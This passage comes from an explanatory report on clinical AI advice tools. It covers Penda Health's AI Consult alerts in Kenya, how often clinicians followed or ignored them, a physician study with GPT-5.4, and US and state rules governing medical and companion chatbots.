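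It also shows that the measured rate of unsafe advice depends heavily on who judges it. Penda's own staff had earlier reviewed 100 visits and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8 percent, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or examined rather different cases.

When people receive too many warnings, they start to ignore them. This *alert fatigue* is already familiar from drug-interaction alerts, and Penda ran into several causes of it while developing the second version of AI Consult:

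- Red alerts appeared for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too minor to justify an interruption. Penda relaxed the threshold.
- Acknowledging one alert could trigger a new check of unfinished notes, which produced another alert. Engineers removed that trigger.
- Some warnings arrived after the officer had already explained the plan to the patient, and officers were reluctant to reverse it. Penda moved the checks earlier.
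- Responses slowed down when many officers used the tool at once. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

Even good alerts initially made little difference. Korom and colleagues measured how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For officers without AI Consult, the software calculated the alerts but did not show them. At first, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

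The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4 percent in the first month to 13 percent afterwards. The first-month reduction could be due to chance. Penda had improved the software's reliability too, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The later randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, which might partly explain its weaker results.

One infant died after warnings from AI Consult had no effect. The child arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not yet display red alerts reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

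In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent (232 cases). The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 484 of those the officer had followed some or all of the advice. Counting only the alerts that officers dismissed would therefore miss most of the unjustified decisions.

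Fully qualified doctors also leave out good advice from AI. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for NOHARM cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but they often omitted appropriate steps that the model had suggested, and they scored below leading models working alone. Adding all the model's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the model's advice alone. However, the scoring rewards completeness, and a doctor may have good reasons for leaving out a step that a rubric includes.

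Clinicians who review answers can therefore miss errors, and a clinic that relies on their review should measure how often this happens, for example by having a second clinician re-examine a random sample of approved answers. Review also takes time. In Korom and colleagues' study, officers with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

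### What the law requires

American federal law relies heavily on this kind of review. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The evidence from Kenya suggests that professionals who can review advice may still fail to correct it.

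That exemption does not cover software that advises patients. A chatbot intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence of safety before a company can sell it. This requirement usually doesn't apply to general wellness products. Woebot's trial version was an investigational device that the FDA had not cleared, so the company could offer it only within an approved study. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use consumer chatbots for triage despite disclaimers, and that such products may need safety evaluation before launch, as medical devices do.

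Kenya's regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, according to Agweyu and colleagues' report of the trial.

Some American states require more specific safeguards. California's Senate Bill 243, as enacted in October 2025, applies to "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Their operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user for help. A mental health chatbot could well fall under both laws, but the clinic's appointment assistant probably would not.

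An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. It also prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan AI produces.

From July 2027, California's law also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, but it sets no maximum for the share of users in crisis that a chatbot may miss. An operator whose crisis banner is as erratic as ChatGPT Health's could report many referrals even if many of the users who most needed one never received it.
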